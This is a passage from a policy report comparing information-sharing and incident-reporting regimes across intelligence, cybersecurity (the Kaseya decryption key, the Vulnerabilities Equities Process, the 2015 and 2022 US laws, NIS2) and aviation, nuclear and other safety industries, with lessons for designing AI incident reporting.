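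Saunders also worried about overload, and warned MI5 and the police not to treat every ambiguous report as the worst case, because that would leave fewer staff for the most serious ones. By November 2021 MI5 had more than 40,000 closed "subjects of interest", people it had once investigated in priority cases. Suppose four of them (an invented figure) were planning attacks, and a computer check caught all four but wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would flag about 404 people, of whom about one in a hundred would be a real threat. A law requiring police to send MI5 every doubtful report would give MI5 more reports to sort without making them easier to sort.

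### What would a duty to share have fixed?

The six cases give different answers.

| Case | Would a duty to share have helped? | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Partly. Hawaii would have learned of Tokyo's interest in its ships | A clear division of the defence between army and navy |
| Venona | Yes for the CIA, and perhaps for Truman, though with unknown effects | A record of whether anyone had told the President |
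| Air India | Yes, more than in any other case | Translators, and better reporting inside CSIS |
| Manchester Arena | Probably not much | Faster reporting inside MI5 |
| Detroit airliner | Partly. Some analysts lacked reports | Better search tools and time to use them |
| Manning | No. Her access was already too wide | Limits on copying, and logs that somebody checked |

Even in the Air India case, the wording of a duty to share would have mattered. If the RCMP had only had to share warnings it found credible, it could have withheld the telex, because it suspected the airline of wanting free security. A duty to pass on every written warning of a bomb would have left CSIS to judge whether the telex was credible.

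Agencies with a duty to share information also need a way to confirm that it arrived. The RCMP said it had sent the telex, the Manchester police believed they had sent the messages, and in January 2000 a CIA officer wrote that the FBI had Mihdhar's travel documents. In each case, the recipient apparently did not have the information. If agencies had logged what they sent and who acknowledged it, someone could have spotted the gap before an attack. Logs of who opens a document can also help catch people who leak information, as Manning did, but only if somebody checks the logs.

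### What inquiries miss

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the well-known cases make sharing seem to fail more often than it does. MI5 and the police disrupted 27 major Islamist plots between May 2013 and July 2019, according to evidence given to the Manchester Arena Inquiry. The Congressional Research Service credits information sharing with helping to stop Najibullah Zazi from bombing the New York subway in 2009. But nobody has published a count of how many attacks information sharing has prevented, and agencies have an interest in choosing flattering examples.

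Cases where secrecy worked are even harder to count, because usually nothing happens. The Magic secret held, and the Allies kept reading Japanese diplomatic messages throughout the war. If Washington had sent more of them to Hawaii, it might have saved the fleet, or Japan might have noticed and changed its codes. The committee could investigate the harm done by keeping the secret, but could only guess what would have happened if it had got out.

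Governments also control much of what inquiries see and publish. According to a history published by the Department of Defense, army and navy boards criticised senior officials in Washington in 1944 over Pearl Harbor, and the government classified the boards' reports and issued only brief press statements. The Manchester inquiry heard most of the evidence on whether MI5 and the police could have prevented the attack in secret hearings, and part of Saunders's report remains secret.

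Saunders questioned the MI5 officers who had handled the intelligence, which earlier reviewers had not done. MI5's official position was that staff had judged at the time that both pieces had nothing to do with terrorism. David Anderson, the lawyer who assessed MI5's internal review in 2017, had repeated this position. But the officers told Saunders that they had recognised a possible terrorist threat, and he found that MI5's account was at times a "retrospective justification".

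## How is cyber incident information shared, and what is held back?

In July 2021 the FBI had a digital key that would unlock computers a criminal gang had locked, but withheld it for almost three weeks. Victims could have used the key the day they received it. Most of the warnings that agencies withheld before terrorist attacks, by contrast, needed interpretation, so nobody can be sure what the recipients would have made of them.

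### The Kaseya key

The gang, REvil, operated from Russia and used *ransomware*, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. On 2 July it attacked through Kaseya, a Florida company whose software lets IT providers manage their customers' computers remotely. About 60 providers and up to 1,500 of their customers, including schools and hospitals, lost access to their files. REvil demanded $70 million for a key to unlock all the files, and Kaseya refused to pay.

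The FBI had secretly obtained a decryption key by getting into REvil's servers, officials told the *Washington Post*. It gave the key to Kaseya on 21 July, 19 days after the attack, according to CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*.

The FBI's main reason for holding back the key was that it planned to disrupt REvil and did not want to tip the gang off. It also said it had to test the key before giving it to victims. Its director, Christopher Wray, told a Senate committee that the FBI had consulted other agencies and allies, and that "we make the decisions as a group, not unilaterally".

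In November Bryan Vorndran, the head of the FBI's cyber division, compared the delay to choosing a slower treatment that cures a disease completely. Chris Inglis, the National Cyber Director, said that acting at once might have shown REvil what the government knew and let the gang escape to attack other customers, but that waiting too long would have created too many victims. Inglis was not in office in July, but he told the committee that the records showed a consensus among the agencies, MeriTalk reported.

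The critics' best evidence concerns the testing. After Kaseya got the key, it asked the security company Emsisoft to build a new unlocking tool around it. Emsisoft already knew REvil's software and said building the tool took minutes, according to MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key As Some MSPs Suffered Encryption*. By then the owner of JustTech, a Maryland IT provider with about 120 affected customers, had begun rebuilding all their systems from scratch, and his staff worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month.

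The planned operation never happened, because REvil's websites went offline in mid-July without any American action. This weakens the FBI's main reason for the last week or so of the delay, though the FBI may have expected the gang to return, as it did in September. Seven weeks after Kaseya received the key, the gang said that one of its programmers had released a universal key by clicking on the wrong thing. If REvil believed this, releasing the key had not exposed the FBI's access to its servers, which suggests that the FBI could have released it earlier at less risk than it feared. But the gang may have lied about how it lost the key.

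The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2021) asked the FBI to explain its legal and policy reasons for withholding the key. When one of them, James Comer, later asked about the cost to victims, Vorndran could not say whether the FBI had estimated it. Without an estimate, it is hard to see how the agencies could have weighed the harm to victims against the benefit of shutting REvil down. To illustrate with invented figures, if 1,000 victims each lost $5,000 a day, keeping the key for ten days would have cost them $50 million. If the delay gave the FBI a one in five chance of shutting REvil down, the shutdown would have had to prevent at least $250 million of later damage to justify the delay.

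In October 2021 several governments reportedly forced REvil offline, and the Justice Department later announced an arrest and charges against gang members. The FBI had handed over the key three months earlier, so the operation did not depend on keeping it secret.

### Flaws that only the government knows about

The FBI's decision was about an attack that had already happened, but agencies also find weaknesses before anyone has used them. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, everyone who uses the software remains exposed to any criminal or foreign government that also finds it.

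The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means the agencies' interests). The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year, Bloomberg News reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to show that the government leaned towards disclosing flaws. But Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that agencies did not follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it did so internally.

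The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) revised the rules for disclosing security flaws that agencies find. It favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to tell the other agencies. The other agencies then have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If the agencies cannot agree, a board of their representatives votes.

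If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board votes to withhold it, the board reconsiders a year later. It must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw.

This process is better than originator control in one respect. The agency that finds a flaw has to argue its case while others vote, whereas originator control lets the agency that produced a report make the first decision alone. But only government agencies vote, not the hospitals and companies that run the software, and several of those agencies want flaws for their own operations. The process also exempts flaws that an agency bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. Sellers who want to sell the same flaw to several buyers will insist on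 confidentiality, so the exemption covers flaws that other people are especially likely to have.

Officials used to say that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but they didn't say how many that was. The first official count appeared in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden published. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had reviewed ten of them in earlier years, which means it had previously voted to keep them secret.

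The page does not give the number of flaws withheld, so readers cannot use it to check the 90% figure. If the 39 disclosed flaws were 90% of that year's decisions, the government withheld about four, but if they were half, it withheld 39. According to the page, the intelligence agencies also do not track how many of the disclosed flaws the makers fixed. A disclosure protects customers only after the maker writes a fix and they install it, so the government cannot say how much protection its disclosures provided.

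The board also has trouble judging risk. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to work out where their code has ended up, because other companies build it into medical devices and banking machines. It would help to know how often somebody else discovers a flaw that the government is keeping, since secrecy does little harm if this is rare. The government has not published this rate or said whether the ten reconsidered flaws came to light because somebody else was using them.

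AI has made the old rules harder to defend. Models can now find flaws in large numbers, and one model may soon find a flaw that another has already found, so a secret flaw is likely to stay secret for less time. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process. A President could make those changes, or change the process to favour keeping flaws secret, without Congress, because the only part written into statute is the duty to report numbers to the intelligence committees.

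### Sharing by choice: the 2015 law

Companies see most attacks first, because the attackers are in their systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make it safe for them to share information about attacks with the government and each other. It covers voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attacker is using or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and "defensive measures" that block such threats.

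The law deals with most of the legal reasons a company's lawyers might give for silence. Companies that share under it are exempt from antitrust liability, and people whose personal information is part of a threat report cannot sue over its disclosure. Sharing does not cost a company its trade secret protection or legal privilege. Members of the public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information laws, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). (The law shares the initials CISA with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which receives much of the information. Here CISA means the agency.)

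Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which expired on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. The bill that reopened the government on 12 November revived the law until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, until the President signed a renewal on 3 February that retroactively covered the gap and ran to 30 September. Another stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026.

The law was therefore still in force in early December 2026, with days left to run. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate had not passed its own version because Democrats had blocked debate on it over two issues unrelated to cybersecurity, military action involving Iran and the bill's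 total cost. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the main obstacle to a separate long-term renewal is Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who wants changes to protect free speech.

The lapse in legal protections in October 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on actual sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). This is only weak evidence that fear of lawsuits was not what kept companies silent, because the lapse lasted just six weeks and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively. A long or permanent lapse could do more harm.

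The renewals also matter to newer programmes. In July 2026 the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI developers, critical infrastructure operators and federal agencies use AI to find and fix software flaws. Industry groups told Congress that the programme depends on the 2015 protections.

### Who actually takes part?

Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies contributing. CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which automatically exchanges threat indicators between computers. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 at the end of 2020 to 135 at the end of 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared had fallen by 93%.

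The legal protections were the same in both years, so they cannot explain the fall. The inspector general attributed most of the drop in volume to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting or retaining contributors. The service therefore relied heavily on a few large contributors, as the economists' models of free-riding would predict.

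These figures leave out some sharing, since many companies exchange warnings through industry centres or call an FBI agent they know. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the 2015 law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telephone networks. The response contained the intruders in the United States and led to warnings to 80 other countries. Wiley Rein is a law firm that has clients who want the law renewed, and it does not show that the companies would have kept quiet without the law. But the example suggests that people share more readily during a serious attack, with investigators they already work with, than through an automatic feed.

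### Sharing by law: the 2022 act

After a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel pipeline, for six days in 2021, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. An organisation covered by the Act must tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying. It must also send updates as it learns more, until the incident is over.

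The clock starts with a reasonable belief, which lets a company look into an alarm briefly before reporting it, but not wait until the investigation is finished. A similar rule covering the Medicare intrusion would have given OpenAI three days to report it, instead of the four weeks it took. (The American law would not have applied to the Medicare case, since it concerns attacks on the reporting organisation's own systems, and Services Australia was the victim.)

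Congress tried to protect the companies it required to report. Under the act, federal and state regulators may not punish a company using information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing, and a court cannot admit the report as evidence. But a regulator that learns the same facts from a newspaper or a customer can still act on them, and the ban on punishment does not apply if the regulator has agreed to accept CISA reports in place of reports made directly to it.

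The protection also depends on the company filing a report. If CISA believes that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what it gets by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it, so a company is safer reporting on time than waiting to be asked. CISA can't fine anyone, which makes it close to a neutral recipient, but a company that ignores it could end up in court.

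The act also addresses the problem in the hijacker and Air India cases, where one agency had a warning that another needed. A federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must give it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must make the reports it receives available to other appropriate agencies within 24 hours. Agencies do not have to judge first whether the report is credible or whether the recipient needs it. A duty like this would have led the agency holding the Air India telex to pass it on.

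None of this was in effect by December 2026, because CISA had to write the detailed rules first. It published a draft in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reported that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still open on 11 November. The rule was still unpublished in early December. National Law Review (2026) expected it to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the act.

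Much of the delay comes from the draft rule's broad scope. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, from dams to banks, and companies objected to the cost, the broad definitions and the overlap with existing duties. CISA held four days of meetings with more than 1,200 participants in June 2026. A narrower rule would cost less and give CISA fewer reports to read, but the agency would miss more of the small incidents that together show a single attacker moving between victims. In November, CISA improved its voluntary reporting form with standard terms for attackers' methods, so that staff can match reports more easily.

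### Forty-five rules at 22 agencies

The complaint about overlap is justified. The 2022 act set up a council of federal agencies to count the existing reporting duties. In 2023 the council found 45 in force, run by 22 agencies, with different deadlines, forms and definitions of an incident.

A hypothetical company is listed on the stock exchange, makes parts for the armed forces and falls under the 2022 act. At 9 a.m. on a Monday it concludes that attackers have encrypted its systems. It must report to the Department of War by 9 a.m. on Thursday and, once the new rule takes effect, to CISA by the same time. If it decides on Wednesday that the attack matters to investors, it has until the following Tuesday to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing that anyone can read, including the attackers. If it holds customers' personal data, many state governments will also want a report.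 Each report takes time from the staff who are trying to get the systems running again.

Reporting rules multiply because each agency wants information that it controls. A banking regulator that relied on CISA for its reports would have to accept CISA's definition of an incident and its decisions about what to pass on. If the regulator writes its own rule, it gets the facts it wants directly and can use its own powers to punish. Intelligence agencies have the same ownership problem, but here the burden of the agencies' unwillingness to rely on one another falls on the companies that report.

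Under the 2022 act, a company that has reported an incident to another agency need not report it again to CISA, provided that the two agencies have signed an agreement and the other agency collects and passes on substantially similar information. This could prevent many duplicate reports. About 72,000 defence contractors already report to the Department of War, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), which is nearly a quarter of the organisations the draft rule would cover. Without an agreement between the department and CISA, all of them would have to report the same incident twice. But agencies are not obliged to sign these agreements, and each one requires an agency to give up some control over what it collects. Companies must also check for themselves that an agreement covers their case.

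### How the European Union does it

The European Union already requires incident reporting across a similar range of industries. Its main cybersecurity law, a 2022 directive known as NIS2, requires companies to submit information in stages, so they can report quickly without sacrificing accuracy.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2022 act (not yet in effect) | Critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
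| US defence contract rules | Defence contractors | Department of War | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
| EU NIS2 directive | Essential and important organisations | The national response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notice |
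| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | For a flaw that attackers are using, 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report after the fix |

NIS2 also requires the national authority to reply to the company, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on how to respond. An American company that reports to CISA has no such right. A quick reply gives companies a practical reason to report early, and the duty to provide one forces governments to employ somebody to read reports as they arrive. Services Australia had nobody doing this.

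Companies that report incidents have less protection in Europe. Under NIS2, the act of notifying cannot increase a company's liability, but there is no general ban on regulators using the report, and the national authority that receives it may also have the power to impose fines. Each of the 27 member states writes the directive into its own law, so a company working in several countries can face several versions. Separate EU rules cover banks and personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point where a company could file one report to satisfy several of these laws.

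Unlike the American equities process, the Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers tell governments about software flaws that attackers are already using, often before a fix exists. This duty starts on 11 September 2026. During negotiations, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the Act would give many government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could exploit and thieves could steal. The final text lets a national response team delay passing on a report for good security reasons. It does not forbid governments from using these reports for their own hacking.

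## Which safeguards have made mandatory reporting work?

The 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents is not yet in effect, so it provides no evidence on whether mandatory reporting works. Aviation has a much longer record. Its best-known reporting scheme began in 1976, and the European Union's current rules have required pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report safety problems since 2015.

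A reporting scheme works only if people submit reports, the reports contain enough detail to be useful, and they reach somebody who can act on them and does. Most of the evidence is about whether reports arrive, because they are easy to count, but a scheme could collect many reports without preventing any accidents.

### A warning that reached one airline

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew was still 44 nautical miles away when a controller cleared them for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. He noticed the chart gave 3,400 feet as the minimum for a nearby stretch, but decided this did not apply to his route. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing everyone on board.

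Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. They landed safely, then looked at the chart again and realised how low they had been. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies the airline as United. That January, United had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. The crew used it, and United warned all its pilots not to descend after such a clearance without checking the other minimum altitudes.

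TWA's pilots did not get this warning. The captain of Flight 514 had seen the 3,400-foot figure and hesitated, so a notice about this exact mistake might well have changed his mind. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot who was unsure about a similar clearance asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

A United employee contacted the Dulles control tower about the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the tower, and the employee came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance only at about 30 miles from the airport. United also showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly, so it decided not to recommend any changes to the FAA.

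The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the words "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion, despite knowing about it for several years, as a contributing cause of the crash. Better sharing between airlines might have saved Flight 514, but the FAA could also have acted on the warnings it already had.

Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a reporting system that would give pilots and controllers immunity.

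### Sending the reports to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA announced a programme that invited pilots, controllers and others to report hazards to the FAA itself. But the FAA also licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules, and it soon recognised that these roles "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by AOPA, an American pilots' association. In August the FAA agreed that the programme would be run by NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots or airlines. The FAA pays for the programme and provides the legal protection, while NASA sets the policy and handles the reports.

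The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Suppose a pilot drifts 500 feet below the altitude a controller assigned and describes what happened on a form she sends to NASA. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with her name on it, returns it to her and keeps no copy. An analyst with experience of that kind of flying removes anything else that could identify her but keeps the details of the mistake. If the report points to a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it. NASA also publishes a selection of reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

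The FAA may not use a report filed with NASA against the person who filed it, but it can still learn of the mistake from other sources, such as radar records. It can then find that the person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they can show that they filed the report within ten days. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

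This safe harbour gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because a dated receipt may save their licence, whereas many others only make reporting less risky. This also makes the number of reports a poor guide to how often mistakes happen, since pilots have the most reason to report mistakes they think someone else noticed.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million safety reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In March 1996 it received 2,568, of which cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and others together filed only 33. NASA said then that it was looking for ways to get more reports from cabin crew and mechanics. In February 2026 flight attendants alone filed 1,302. By 1996 NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing a reporter's identity, which probably helped to build trust.

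NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. This shows that some reports reach people who can act, though not how often they do so. NASA credits the scheme with a large part in the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. It also says the scheme contributed to crew training that encourages junior pilots to speak up, and to the system that warns pilots when another aircraft is too close. Accident investigations had pointed to some of the same problems, so the scheme was not the only cause of these changes. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

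It is also hard to know how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a rare estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach one of the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten smaller channels add to the main one, and air traffic staff file 7% of the reports. But a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass that somebody else will find. A pilot who briefly flies too low leaves much less evidence, so pilots may report a far smaller share of such mistakes.

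### Investigating without punishing

The NASA scheme excludes accidents because they need a thorough investigation that identifies the people involved. The United States gives this job to the NTSB, which has no power to fine an airline, ground an aircraft or take away a licence. Airlines, manufacturers and unions can take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim think these parties cooperate partly to get access to the information. Federal law also keeps the Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, so plaintiffs cannot use those conclusions against a manufacturer that helped to reach them.

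However, the NTSB can only recommend changes. Before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, it had urged the FAA to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB simulated the collision and found that this equipment would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. In February 2026 it complained that the ALERT Act, a bill responding to the collision, would not fully implement its recommendations.

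### Europe's duty to report

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, aircraft engineers, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and some other staff to report any event that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety and falls into one of the listed categories. They can report anything else voluntarily.

Suppose an engineer at a Spanish airline finds a cracked part on 1 June. He has until 4 June to tell his employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the Spanish authority. If the airline's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days of the engineer's report, and normally the final results within three months. The authority copies the report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in its own database, so regulators elsewhere in Europe might not see it until early July. If the Spanish authority thinks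 the crack matters to another country, though, it must tell that country as soon as possible.

The first report only has to cover what the airline knows so far, and the later deadlines give it time to find the cause. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules work the same way.

The European scheme has no equivalent of NASA, so the authority that receives a report may also regulate the airline. The regulation therefore bars the authority from using a report to assign blame. Governments must not bring proceedings over an accidental breach of the rules that they know about only because someone reported it, and employers may not punish staff for what they report. These protections do not cover deliberate misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Each country must choose a body that staff can complain to if an employer violates these protections.

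The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) covers the regulation's first four years. The database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. To separate the regulation's effect from growth in air traffic, the Commission's contractor used figures from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how many reports would have arrived without the regulation. The actual number was higher. Reports were also about 10% more complete, meaning reporters left fewer required fields blank.

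This is good evidence that the regulation increased the number of reports, but not that staff became more willing to speak up. Airlines may already have been collecting some of the extra reports without passing them on. Many countries also store compulsory and voluntary reports together, so the Commission could not say how many people reported by choice.

The protections probably did not cause much of the increase, because many of them barely existed. The Commission found that 11 countries had not set up the required complaints body. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew of one in their country. Only seven countries had any arrangement with their courts or prosecutors over the use of reports. The protections could not have reassured people who had never heard of them, though some may have trusted their employer's rules.

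The evidence is weaker on what happened to the reports afterwards. Some countries put reports in the database without telling the other countries concerned. Of 25 industry representatives, 23 said it was unclear what authorities did with reports. National authorities said that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. The Commission found no clear improvement in analysis or follow-up.

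The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. But it had started to fall in 2014, before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were in force. The Commission thought the regulation had contributed to the fall but could draw no firm conclusion about its effect on accidents. It also estimated that the benefits were 1.14 times the costs, a thin margin given that the number of accidents the regulation prevented is unknown.

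### Two channels for nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators of American nuclear power plants to notify it of serious events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type, and to send a written report within 60 days. It publishes both the notifications and the reports. The operators also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from incidents among them in confidence.

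The industry set up the institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Like the TWA crash, the accident followed a similar incident. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators had mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so.

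A public notice lets the regulator respond and lets outsiders check the industry's record, while a confidential channel lets a plant manager admit an embarrassing mistake to people who run similar plants. American nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to be frank with each other. Most sold electricity in separate areas, so they seldom competed for customers, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Serious accidents are too rare for their number to be good evidence of which channel did more good.

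Reporting has a similar structure at the international level. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally needs its own reporting system before it can join the one for power plants, so national staff can pick out the incidents that matter elsewhere.

### The same design on the railways

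The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation scheme. Its Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends reports to NASA, which removes the names. But by 2022 only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined, according to a GAO report that Wei and Heim cite. Some companies later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

The difference may be who decides whether to take part. A pilot can write to NASA regardless of what her airline thinks of the scheme, but a train driver can use the railway scheme only if his employer has joined. Much of what he fears is discipline from that employer, and NASA's neutrality does not help him if the employer stays out.

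In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems had picked up only about 14% of the cases in which care harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not recognised most of the rest as events they should report. Immunity would not have helped in those cases, because staff were not deliberately withholding reports.

A complete record of serious harm would still leave out most of what hospitals could learn. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a law covering only major harm would have excluded more than 99% of them.

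A legal duty seems to produce reports about medical products. One analysis estimated that device manufacturers, which must report malfunctions and injuries, file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. But manufacturers only have to report problems they hear about, and they depend on doctors and patients to tell them.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim, who completed their work at the research organisation RAND, compared reporting in nine American industries to help people design a scheme for AI. They looked at aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any scheme by seven choices, which make it easier to see how the two aviation schemes differ:

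| Choice | Options | NASA scheme | European regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, companies, the public, governments | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Aviation staff to employers, then employers to authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety | Safety, including some security events |
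| How far the danger has developed | A flaw, people's exposure to it, a near miss, actual harm | Hazards and near misses | All, including accidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for listed events, otherwise voluntary |
| Identity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Alerts and published extracts | Shared database, analysis, corrective action |

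The first choice is whether a scheme is meant for learning or accountability, and it limits the others. Wei and Heim found that schemes rarely pursue both, because the two goals need opposite designs. Regulators need names to punish unsafe companies, but researchers get more candid accounts without them. Industries therefore tend to run several schemes at once. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, alongside compulsory reports of certain accidents and collisions.

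Under mandatory schemes, reports of severe harm usually go to a regulator and name the company, while voluntary schemes usually collect near misses, often through a body that cannot punish anyone. This division makes sense because a government can much more easily enforce a duty to report a crash, which others will notice, than a duty to report a mistake that only the crew knows about.

Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, so their comparison is better evidence of what established schemes look like than of why they succeed. A failed scheme might have had many of the same features. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits. They doubt that the NASA model would transfer easily to AI, partly because AI companies compete fiercely.

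### What each safeguard does

Seven safeguards recur in these schemes, and each addresses a different reason for staying silent. The evidence for them varies a lot:

| Safeguard | Reason for silence that it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | Fear that whoever reads the report will punish the reporter | Plausible. Aviation staff send NASA over 100,000 reports a year, but few railways joined its other scheme |
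| Safe harbour | Fear of fines, dismissal or lawsuits | Plausible. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would report more if courts could not demand the reports |
| Clear triggers | Doubt about what counts, or a chance to exploit vague wording | Measured. Complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% where US states closed a loophole |
| Early deadline with later updates | The wish to wait until every fact is certain | Plausible. European reports grew more complete, but the required fields may explain this |
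| Feedback | The belief that reporting changes nothing | Plausible. European airlines complain about its absence, and some railways left a scheme they thought ineffective |
| Penalties for silence | Silence is cheaper than reporting | Partly measured. Identity theft complaints fell 10.1% under a duty to report breaches to state officials |
| Duty on recipients to pass reports on | The recipient's wish to control information | Measured only for volume. More than 2.5 million reports were in the European database by 2019 |

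The strongest evidence that a legal duty to report can reduce harm to the public comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report breaches. Complaints fell by 10.1% where companies had to notify the state's attorney general, perhaps because they took more care when an official with the power to sue would hear about a breach. The study does not show whether the same would happen in industries where victims are less likely to notice the harm and complain.

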